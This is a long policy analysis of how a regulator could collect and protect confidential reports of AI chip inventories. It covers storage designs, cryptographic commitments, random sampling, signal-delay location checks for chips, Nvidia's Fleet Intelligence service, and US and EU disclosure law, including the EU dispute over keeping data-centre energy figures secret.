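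Logs cannot record what officials remember, so officials with access should not own shares in reporting companies or their main suppliers, or handle files on recent employers. They could also be required to wait a year before joining a competitor of a company whose plans they have read. A much longer ban would discourage the few chip specialists the regulator could hire from joining, and most purchase plans are worth little after a year. The same rules should cover contractors, including those who maintain the database.

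People who did not build the system should test it. CISA itself assessed the chemical database before authorising its use, according to a letter from its then director that Grassley published. Services Australia used penetration testers to confirm the portal's weakness after OpenAI reported it. Kwon called that intrusion "not super-sophisticated", so the same testers might well have found the problem earlier. A chip regulator should commission a test before it accepts any reports, then every year and after each major change. The testers should also try to steal data as a dishonest official would, using records of invented companies instead of real ones.

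### How copies add risk

Each additional copy gives an attacker another place to try. Suppose five offices each hold the complete register, and each has a 2 percent chance of a breach in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 = 0.096, or 9.6 percent.

If each of five copies has an independent 2 percent risk of being breached each year, the chance of at least one breach over five years is about 40 percent. The 2 percent figure is illustrative, and the actual risk may be rising. Greig cites incident-response firms that had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches in the past month than the year before. If the yearly risk for each copy doubled to 4 percent, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 18.5 percent.

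The risks may not be independent, because different offices often use the same software. In January 2024, flaws in one product exposed both the chemical database and CISA Gateway, another of the agency's systems. If all five copies always failed together, the chance of at least one breach would be 2 percent instead of 9.6. But an intruder may also find a password in one office that opens the files in another, which raises the risk to each copy and could push the total above 9.6 percent.

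When every copy is complete, one breach can expose the whole register, so reducing the number of copies helps most. This doesn't apply if each office holds only part of the information.

### Three ways to store the register

A central database stores the cloud company's full entries with everyone else's. An analyst can add up the capacity of the company's two linked sites and see within minutes that the total exceeds 10^20 operations per second. The analyst can also check whether a leasing company has reported the same chips. This design is the best for timely analysis but also the most dangerous, because one break-in can expose every company's full entry.

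Alternatively, the company can keep the report. The regulator records only that the report exists and whom to contact. Inspectors read it at the company's office or in a reading room, where company staff bring it on their own laptop and take it away afterwards. A break-in at the regulator then reveals little more than the names of the reporting companies. The company could still change the report between visits, but a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the report's contents without revealing them, would let inspectors detect this.

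This arrangement makes analysis slow. If two inspectors need a day for each company, 15 companies take 30 working days of staff time every quarter. 300 companies would take 600 days, which is full-time work for about ten inspectors. To find chips that two companies have both reported, the inspectors must carry notes from one list to the other, and those notes are another copy of the data. All the companies could bring their lists to the reading room on the same day, but the room would then hold a central database for that day. If a flood or a cyberattack threatened several sites at night, the regulator would have to telephone each company to find out what was there.

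With split storage, the regulator divides each entry among separate systems. The cloud company's first site might look like this:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity file | Site K-418: company, owner, main user, street address, contact |
| Capacity file | Site P-902: 60,000 H100s installed, 2,000 stored, 75 MW, linked to P-377 at 800 Gbit/s |
| Link table | K-418 is P-902 |

An analyst with only the capacity file can see that P-902 and P-377 form a cluster above the threshold, but not whose it is. If an inspector has to visit, two officials approve a search of the link table for that site only. This might take an hour. The system has to give the owner's and the operator's reports the same site code before it separates them, so that it can catch double counting.

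If each of the three files has an independent 2 percent risk of a breach in a given year, the chance of losing at least one is 5.9 percent, and the chance of an intruder stealing all three is about 1 in 125,000. A single database with the same 2 percent risk would be breached less often, but each breach could expose everything.

That advantage depends on keeping the systems separate. If one administrator account could open all three files, and an intruder had a 1 percent chance of taking it over, the risk of losing all three would be at least 1 percent, or 1,250 times the figure for independent systems. The intruder at the US bank regulator used an account with administrator privileges. Each file therefore needs its own administrators and keys, and preferably different software.

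Keeping identities and capacities in separate files mainly protects the capacity figures of smaller sites, because a reader of the capacity file could recognise some of the largest data centres from their power alone. A stolen identity file would still give a saboteur the addresses of the smaller sites. Officials need the identity file less often than the capacity file, so the regulator could keep it on a computer without an internet connection, as long as someone could consult it in an emergency.

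For the basic inventory, split storage is probably the best compromise. It might delay an inspection by an hour, while company-held records could delay a comparison across many companies by weeks. With at most 15 reporting companies, inspectors could manage without a register, though they would still be slow in an emergency. An export-control team tracing a shipment might need so many links in a day that officials started approving requests without reading them. The regulator could give such a team access to the full entries for one country or supplier until the case closed.

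## Checking an inventory while revealing little of it

A company makes a cryptographic commitment to its chip list by calculating a short code from the list and submitting it on the filing date. If the company later changes even one serial number, the list will no longer match the code. The company can also build the code so that an inspector can check a few entries without seeing the others.

### Committing to a record

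The code comes from a hash function, a public calculation that turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a hash of 256 binary digits. Anyone who has the text can calculate its hash almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the text, or to find two texts with the same hash.

Hashing the record alone does not keep it secret, because an outsider can guess its contents and check each guess against the hash. Suppose the outsider knows the format of the entries and has narrowed one of them down to 10,000 possible sites and 1,000 possible capacity values. That leaves 10 million possible records, which take ten seconds to test at a million hashes per second.

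The company therefore adds a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret:

c = H(record, salt)

Here H is the hash function and c is the commitment. With a 256-bit salt, the spy would have to try about 10^77 salts for each of the 10 million records. To open the commitment, the company hands over the record and the salt, and the inspector recalculates c. Every record needs its own salt, because if the company used one salt for the whole list, an inspector who had seen one entry could guess all the others.

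A company can commit to a false chip count, since false records have valid hashes too. But it must choose that count before it knows what inspectors will check, and it cannot change it afterwards.

### Opening one entry of a long list

A Merkle tree combines the commitments for a whole list into one hash, the root. For a list of four chips, the company calculates:

h1 = H(record 1, salt 1), and h2, h3 and h4 in the same way

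h12 = H(h1, h2)

h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

The company files only the root. If an inspector later asks for record 3, the company supplies that record, its salt, h4 and h12. The inspector calculates h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the root. Because of the salts, h4 and h12 reveal nothing about the other three chips.

Doubling the list adds only one level to the tree. A tree with 17 levels has room for 131,072 entries, so a company with 100,000 chips needs only 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, to prove that one of them was on its list.

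The number of hashes in a proof reveals the approximate length of the list. A company can hide the length by adding empty entries, but inspectors who pick entries at random will open many empty ones. If a company with 60,000 chips added enough empty entries to fill a 17-level tree, an inspector would have to open about 655 entries to see 300 chips.

The law could require companies to sort the list by serial number. Suppose customs officers seize a smuggled H100 and the regulator asks every company whether it had listed that chip. A company that had not listed it can prove this by opening the two neighbouring entries, with serial numbers just below and just above the chip's, because a sorted list would have placed the chip between them. A company that had listed it as installed would have to explain how the chip left the building.

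### A declaration that opens in stages

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applied this method to a much harder case. The United States had asked North Korea for a complete list of its nuclear weapons, materials and sites early in any disarmament process. If the talks failed, the United States would have a list of targets. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the complete list at the outset but reveal it site by site as the talks progressed. Glaser and Philippe (2017) had explored a similar idea for warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*.

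The design starts with a grid of 151,200 points over the map of North Korea, spaced one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly 1.9 by 1.4 kilometres. Each point has its own entry in a Merkle tree. Perhaps 100 to 200 entries would describe a site, and all the others would contain a commitment to "nothing here". An outsider who saw the root could not tell how many sites there were.

A site's entry has two layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, along with a hash of the inner layer. The inner layer gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer layer first and the inner one just before inspectors arrived. Each entry would also include a random number supplied by the inspectors, to prove that North Korea prepared the commitment after receiving that number.

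The grid also helps reveal omissions. If US officials suspect a secret site, they give North Korea its coordinates, and North Korea must open the entry for that location. If the entry lists the site, inspectors can visit it later. If the entry is empty, a special inspection has to show that nothing prohibited is going on there. North Korea would therefore take a considerable risk by leaving a site out.

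A compute regulator could use similar stages for the details that companies keep:

| When | What the company reveals |
|---|---|
| Every quarter | The root of its chip list |
| After a random draw | Serial number, model, status and site number of the selected chips |
| Before a visit | Address and hall |
| If something does not match | Supplier, tenant and shipping papers |

The map grid is harder to copy for AI chips because they have many owners. If officials suspected a hidden cluster in a warehouse, they would have to ask every reporting company to open its entry for that point on the map. This would alert the company hiding the chips, so inspectors should already be at the warehouse when the question goes out. A grid is also unsuitable for random checks, for which a sorted chip list works better. With 150 sites among 151,200 grid entries, an inspector would open about 1,000 entries for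 each site found.

Both designs depend on the hash function. Philippe and colleagues note that older functions typically failed when someone found two texts with the same hash, as happened with SHA-1. A company that could find such a pair might commit to one chip list and later present another. The proposed remedy is to combine several hash functions, so that the commitment stays binding as long as one of them is sound.

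Commitments alone do not let a regulator calculate with hidden figures. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. A cloud company could use one to prove that the restricted customers on its committed list have less than 12 million TPP. Totals across several companies would need a joint calculation. Both methods cover only what the companies recorded, so someone still has to inspect the chips.

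### Checking a random sample

Once the company has filed its root, a random draw can decide which entries it must open. Neither side should control the draw, because the company would choose chips it knows are there, and a corrupt inspector might do the same. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using public random number generators for a similar task. A state would file a protected declaration of its missile silos, the public number would select some, and satellite images would show whether they were empty.

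If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, one random check fails to notice with probability 1 − f. The probability that n checks find at least one missing chip is therefore about

1 − (1 − f)^n

For the invented cloud company's site with 60,000 installed H100s, the results are:

| Missing chips | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (1 percent) | 63 percent | 95 percent | Almost 100 percent |
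| 60 (0.1 percent) | 10 percent | 26 percent | 95 percent |

With 300 checks, the regulator sees only 0.5 percent of the list but can catch most diversions that matter for export control. If 758 chips were missing, enough to reach the November 2026 threshold for restricted customers, the regulator would have about a 98 percent chance of discovering that chips were gone. But a dishonest employee who sold 60 chips, worth $1.8 million at $30,000 each, would probably go undetected.

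These figures hardly depend on the length of the list, but they do depend on how chips are taken from a site. H100s of this version usually sit eight to a server, so an inspector who opens 300 servers sees 2,400 chips. But if 1 percent of the chips are missing because a thief took whole servers, the chance of finding a gap is still 95 percent. If the thief took single chips from many servers, the inspector is almost certain to find a gap.

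The formula also holds only if inspectors recognise a missing chip. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment, according to which non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers replaced servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If such fakes deceived inspectors half the time, 300 checks with 1 percent of chips missing would have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, instead of 95 percent.

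Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of the company's representatives and testing whether the equipment works. The strongest test is attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, so an empty box with a label would fail.

Inspectors can also photograph the equipment. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors upload the pictures, with times and coordinates, to a database at the Bureau of Industry and Security, but this database would be very useful to saboteurs. The regulator could instead store only a hash of each picture and leave the file with the company. The company could not then replace the file without being detected.

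Inspecting a site by video costs less than travelling to it. An auditor can direct an employee with a camera through the building and ask to see a particular rack or a code written on paper. These unexpected requests make it harder to substitute a prepared recording or an AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald still rate video below on-site inspection and would use it partly to follow up suspicions.

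The regulator can also ask the company to send in selected chips. Under this proposal, the company would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check and return them. A smuggler could fly a chip from southern China to Kuala Lumpur within two days, but would have to remove it from a server in use and get it through customs.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that such requests would add little to the work data centres already do. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 60,000 chips replaces 270 a year, so sending in 300 would more than double its yearly swaps. The argument holds for a handful of chips per site, or for a sample spread across a whole country, but not for a thorough check of one company.

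### Chips that nobody listed

Sampling an inventory cannot find chips that were never listed. If a company lists 60,000 chips and hides 5,000 more in a warehouse, inspectors can check all 60,000 entries without finding anything wrong. International nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq, where they failed to detect a secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald attribute that failure partly to a system that relied heavily on inspecting facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency later began to assess a much broader range of information about each country.

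For AI chips, sales records are the best place to start:

unexplained chips = chips sold into the country − chips listed − chips scrapped − chips exported

Suppose sellers delivered 100,000 chips. Companies list 92,000 of them and have scrapped 500 and exported 1,500, which leaves 6,000 unaccounted for. Serial numbers would show which chips these are and who bought them first.

After that, the chips are often hard to trace. Nvidia sells through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers can forge shipping papers and hide behind shell companies, and they expect document checks alone to work only against fairly unsophisticated offenders.

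Electricity data can narrow the search. At their rated power, 6,000 H100s need 4.2 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice at a supposed furniture warehouse. If the smuggler divides them among ten ordinary data centres, each uses only 420 kilowatts more. Satellite images might show new cooling units at a large site whose operator had reported no new chips, but they would not reveal the ten smaller installations, and neither method detects chips still in their crates. For small stocks, the regulator would depend on sales records and on what customs officers find.

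### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also provide evidence of its location, because a signal takes time to reach it. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance.

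Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the answer arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most this far away:

200,000 km/s × 0.005 s ÷ 2 = 500 km

The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and every device on the way adds delay. Each millisecond the chip spends preparing its answer adds 100 kilometres to the limit. Radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast as signals in fibre, so a cautious regulator would allow for 750 kilometres.

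Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets an answer in 5 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Johor. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. But it could be in Kuala Lumpur, a little over 300 kilometres from Singapore, or in Singapore itself. The test would not detect a cloud company moving 4,000 chips from Johor to Kuala Lumpur.

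A long delay proves little, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer may be in China or in Johor behind a slow connection. Measuring from several landmarks can reduce the uncertainty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how to estimate a chip's position from its distances to several servers, possibly with help from satellite links, which would require the owner to install antennas.

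Estimates of the accuracy of location checks vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from CSET, a research centre on security and technology. The Center for AI Safety, which supports location checks, gives about 50 miles. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) expects the checks to identify only the country in typical cases, but notes that a landmark very close to the chip could give much greater precision.

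The low precision of delay tests is partly an advantage for a confidential register. An export official may need to know only that a chip is not in China, and a delay test can show that without producing an address that someone could steal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a secure device that measures its own position and reports only that it is in a permitted area. If the landmark measures the position instead, the device could delay its answers so that the result is just precise enough to confirm the region.

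Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another method that reveals even less, in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm that they can still reach one another. This would detect an owner selling a few of the machines abroad, but not moving the entire group together.

### From prototypes to Nvidia's service

Researchers have shown a basic version of the delay test on Nvidia's H100. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. For operation at scale, Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the chips' software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The top of that annual range is less than the price of 420 GPUs.

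In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service, later named Fleet Intelligence, that customers would install themselves. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* cites an Nvidia official as saying the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers.

Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 and presented it mainly as a way to find overheating, faulty or idle chips. The program on the customer's machines can read data but not change settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code. The service offers attestation, a cryptographic check of a chip's identity, only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can monitor H100s and H200s, but it is much less useful for these older chips, which many companies still own.

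On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

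Nvidia says the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a single cluster at the reporting threshold of the 2023 US order. The trial is substantial but covers a small part of the world's AI chips. Nvidia has not published how often the location check is wrong or how well it withstands deception.

Some businesses will accept the requirement if it speeds up their orders. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would use the tool if that helped customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he worried that the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

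Having Nvidia run the checks creates a confidentiality problem. The service sends data on power consumption and utilisation as well as identity, so Nvidia could learn that a customer's chips are idle, or that they are all in use and the customer urgently needs more. Nvidia sells chips to these customers and has invested in some of their competitors. An independent organisation could run the landmarks instead and collect only signatures and delays.

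### How location checks can fail

Someone who wants to fake a chip's location can easily delay its signal to a landmark, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. Speeding the signal up is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed cables could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This mainly threatens systems that estimate distance from typical internet speeds. If the regulator instead uses the physical limit of 750 kilometres for 5 milliseconds, a better cable cannot make a chip in China appear to be within range of Singapore.

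Extracting the secret key from a smuggled chip would be much worse, because an ordinary computer in Johor could then answer in the chip's place and the delay would look correct. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore calls for stronger physical protection of keys than existing chips have. An attacker could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements, so a regulator should not rely on just one landmark.

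The chip must also be switched on and connected. The test cannot locate the invented company's 2,000 stored H100s or chips in transit, when smugglers often divert them. Some owners keep clusters off the internet for good security reasons. If one of their chips does not respond, the regulator needs another way to check it.

A regulator can learn from a missing response only if it knows which chips should respond. IAPS therefore recommends combining delay checks with a central chip registry. If every new chip had to check in, the designer could compare the responses with its production records and list the chips that had never responded. Some would be in storage, but the list would also include chips that no company had reported. Only about 100,000 chips are in Nvidia's service, so such a list would currently be far too long to investigate.

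Avellar and Grunewald would use delay checks continuously, follow up anomalies by video, and reserve visits for the most serious cases. This seems sensible, especially because the bureau has few inspectors. Someone who defeats the delay check must also deceive an auditor who can ask to see any rack.

### Would location checks make chips less secure?

Nvidia has campaigned against mandatory chip controls with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is hidden access to a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. The Center for AI Safety replies that the Chip Security Act rules out requirements for kill switches or for features that stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It adds that a delay test measures only travel time, needs no change to the hardware, and gives no hidden access.

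This reply deals well with the claim that location checks need a kill switch, but it is less convincing on ordinary software faults. Attackers can probe any program that answers messages from outside, and a fault in one that runs on every exported chip would affect many customers at once. Publishing the source code and limiting the program to signing a random number both help, but Fleet Intelligence does far more than that. Customers can examine the program on their own machines, but they can't examine everything that happens to their data on Nvidia's servers.

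Nvidia's position has also become less clear. Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, has called the proposed requirements potentially infeasible. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, that they could comply. Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that it considers some form of location check practical.

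Foreign buyers may distrust even technically sound checks, as China's questions to Nvidia about the H20 suggest. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures will preserve or erode trust in American technology. Landmarks outside US control and independent tests of the software could reassure some buyers, though probably not the Chinese government.

Their suspicion that tracking will lead to remote control has some basis. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. A government or attacker that could withhold licences might then be able to shut down a data centre. Supporters of location checks would have a stronger case if they kept the two proposals separate and supported a permanent legal ban on using the location software to disable chips.

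## Passing reports on and publishing totals

A regulator that stores chip reports safely will still receive requests for them. Suppose the invented cloud company has reported 60,000 H100s at one address. Within a year, the regulator might hear from all of these people:

| Who asks | Possible reason | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Another agency | To study a merger of two cloud companies | Written request to the regulator |
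| A legislator | To prepare a debate on chip exports | Committee request |
| A rival company | To support a lawsuit | Subpoena or court order |
| A journalist | To find out who controls the most chips | Freedom-of-information request |
| A local resident | To learn what the site does to water supplies and electricity bills | Freedom-of-information request or planning hearing |
| A foreign government | To trace smuggled chips | Agreement between governments |

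In the United States, an agency may be able to refuse a journalist's request for a report under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, but the exemptions do not justify withholding information from Congress. In a lawsuit between the cloud company and a rival, a judge can order the company to produce its own inventory, perhaps only to the rival's outside lawyers, in which case the rival does not need the regulator's copy.

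### The Trade Secrets Act and exemption 4

The US Trade Secrets Act punishes federal officials for unauthorised disclosures. It covers more than trade secrets, including a company's operations, equipment, confidential statistics, income and spending, so it very probably covers a chip inventory. Its main weakness is the exception for disclosures "authorized by law". For example, if Congress lets the regulator share reports with the tax authority, an official who does so commits no offence.

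Companies cannot sue under the Act, but they can use general administrative law to challenge an agency's decision to release their reports. The Supreme Court held this in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), after Chrysler sued to stop the government from releasing workforce reports it had to file as a government contractor. A cloud company could bring the same kind of challenge if it learned of the release in time. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn companies before releasing confidential commercial information in response to a freedom-of-information request.

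Whether the journalist gets the report would often depend on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. It covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person. For decades, most courts treated compulsory reports as confidential only if their release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

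The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much each shop in the country received in food-stamp payments. The Agriculture Department released the shops' names and addresses but withheld the sales figures. The Court held that information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too, but it did not decide whether that promise is always necessary.

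The cloud company's chip count would probably pass this test if the regulator had promised confidentiality. The address of a giant campus would probably fail, since Epoch AI publishes satellite analyses of such sites. A company would struggle to claim that a GPU count it has already announced is private, so the test gives companies a reason to announce less.

A 2016 amendment limits the effect of the ruling. An agency may withhold information only if it reasonably expects disclosure to harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Court did not apply the amendment because the newspaper's request was older. Lower courts disagree about what counts as harm under exemption 4. Under a strict reading, an agency might have to release a three-year-old chip count because it would be of little use to a competitor.

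Export reports, bank examinations (under exemption 8), surveys under the Defense Production Act and classified files have separate protection. Exemption 4 would matter most for a new register that Congress created without a confidentiality clause.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power used in training and, if asked, to give that information to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It does not create a register of chips. Article 78 requires the officials who apply the Act to handle the information they receive in a way that protects business secrets, public and national security, and the effectiveness of inspections.

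The article also contains three duties that the 2024 US proposal lacked. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must have adequate cybersecurity, and they must delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. A regulator that collected floor plans in case they became useful would break the first duty, even if nobody leaked them.

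Article 78 sets no penalty for officials who leak confidential information. It also leaves the details to EU and national law, so journalists in Sweden and Germany might get different answers to the same request.

### Limits on use

A ban on disclosure controls who sees a report, but restricting what lawful readers do with it requires a limit on use. Suppose the regulator passes the cloud company's report to a tax office, as a statute allows. The tax office notices that the company has claimed tax deductions for 65,000 chips and sends it a bill. Although nobody has leaked anything, other companies will hear about the bill and may become less frank with the regulator. A limit on use would prevent this, and would also stop the government's buyers from using a report to their advantage in price negotiations.

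The case against a strict limit is that officials would have to ignore wrongdoing. If a report suggested that a site's diesel generators were breaking air-pollution rules, an environmental inspector could not act on it. A law could let officials use reports for export enforcement, emergencies, serious crimes and punishing false reports, but not for tax assessments, procurement or minor regulatory offences. Officials could still investigate the excluded matters using evidence from other sources.

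US census law shows how easily such a limit can fail. It lets the Census Bureau use companies' answers only for statistics. In 1961, the Supreme Court held in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* that the Federal Trade Commission could still demand the copies a company had kept of its own census forms, because the law protected only the government's copies. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the following year. A compute-reporting law should protect companies' copies of their reports from the start, but not the underlying inventory, or a company could put evidence out of investigators' reach by reporting it.

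If a government wants only national totals, a statistical agency is probably the best body to collect the data. When such an agency collects information for purely statistical purposes under a promise of confidentiality, a 2002 US law forbids any other use without consent. An official who wilfully discloses the information faces up to five years in prison. This protection is much stronger than the Trade Secrets Act's, but it would also prevent the government from sending an inspector to a particular building because of something in a report.

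### Europe's dispute over secret energy figures

The strongest demands for publication concern electricity and water, not chips. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), EU law requires operators to report by 15 May on the previous year for every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. About 400 H100s in standard servers would reach that level, so the resulting register should cover many sites that satellite analysts miss. It includes each site's electricity and water use, waste heat and cooling, but no chip counts. The public sees consumption only as totals for each member state and the EU, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*.

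A March 2024 regulation requires the Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) traced this clause to the industry. The Commission's December 2023 draft had provided only that the data should appear in aggregated form. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope then each proposed the same wording, which would also block freedom-of-information requests, and the Commission adopted it almost unchanged.

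The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. This is partly true, because the draft already limited publication to aggregates. But the draft had not ruled out individual requests, and most of the legal objections concern ruling them out. Kristina Irion, an information-law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, told Schmidt and Joyner that officials should decide case by case which figures are commercially sensitive. Microsoft said it supports more transparency as long as confidential business information stays protected.

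Sources close to the Commission gave Schmidt and Joyner a more practical reason: operators might stop reporting if each site's figures became public. That is a serious concern for any register, but reporting has been poor even with the figures kept secret. By April 2026, only 36 percent of eligible data centres had reported, and the Commission considered only 80 percent of their data reliable. Without a comparable register that publishes its entries, it's hard to know whether publication would make reporting worse, and enforcement may matter more than whether the figures are public.

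The low response also makes the totals unreliable. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană este acuzată că ascunde consumul uriaș de energie și apă* gives the Commission's total for 2025 as 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity, 26 percent more than in 2024. The International Energy Agency's estimate for 2024 was 68 terawatt-hours, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). The Commission's 2025 total is less than a third of the Agency's 2024 estimate, and some of the 26 percent increase may come from more operators filing reports. Because the figures for each site are secret, outsiders cannot check which data centres are missing.

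In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, 2026). The Commission kept the secrecy but added public labels in its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*, published on 21 September 2026. The database will produce the first labels by 15 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026).

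Each label will grade a site from A to G on two ratios, one for energy and one for water. The energy ratio, power usage effectiveness, is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. An A requires 1.15 or less, and a G means more than 1.9. A site that draws 115 megawatts, 100 of them for its computers, would get an A for energy. A site that draws 10 megawatts, 5 of them for its computers, would get a G. The first site puts more than eleven times as much load on the local grid, but a resident could not learn this from the labels.

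The technology trade association CCIA objects to the labels for a different reason, arguing that they overlook engineering and geographic realities (Peters (2026), in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). A site in southern Spain does need more cooling than one in Finland, so this is a fair criticism of ranking sites by efficiency. But it isn't an argument for hiding how much electricity they use.

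### The right to environmental information

Opponents of the secrecy clause rely mainly on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. The investigative organisation Lighthouse Reports describes in *Data Centre Silence* (2026) how it requested the full data in all 27 member states. In September it filed a complaint with the committee that oversees the convention. Its *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that people cannot take part in decisions about a data centre without knowing its demands on the grid and the water supply. The committee was due to consider in November whether to accept the complaint. On 10 November Nicolás González Casares, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, also called for consumption figures for each site.

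The convention's committee has found the EU in breach five times, according to Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate*, but those cases concerned access to courts and public participation. The organisation also cites an EU rule that could matter more here. If information relates to emissions into the environment, the public interest in disclosure overrides commercial interests without officials weighing the two.

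It is less certain whether a data centre's electricity use counts as information on emissions. Charis Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, relied on this rule when he asked the Commission for site-level data from Greece. He cited a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "emissions" broadly, but the Court also warned that the term does not include everything with some link to emissions. Electricity use is more closely linked to emissions than a chip count, which would probably fall outside the rule. A government could keep energy figures in a separate register to reduce the risk of having to release chip counts along with them.

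Papaevangelou offered to accept the data with each site's name replaced by a number. This would protect a site that resembles many others, but not one large enough to recognise from its electricity use.

### Residents and operators in the United States

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9183, would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the agency would post the reports online, except for confidential commercial information. The agency could fine an operator that was six months late, though the bill sets no amount. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

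The Senate version defines the exception by referring to exemption 4 (U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026)). An operator that customarily keeps its electricity use private could therefore try to withhold that figure, which residents want. The bill's instruction that operators prepare reports in a form suitable for publication would weaken that claim, because the government would be telling operators to expect publication. If Congress wants the public to see electricity and water use, listing those fields as public in the law would be safer.

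The bill would require the agency's reporting guidelines to include both electrical capacity and "performance per watt", which together could reveal computing capacity. An H100 performs about 1.41 trillion operations per second per watt at its rated power. If a report gave that figure and 70 megawatts for the chips, a reader could multiply them and get 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The agency could publish the electricity figure and keep the performance figure confidential.

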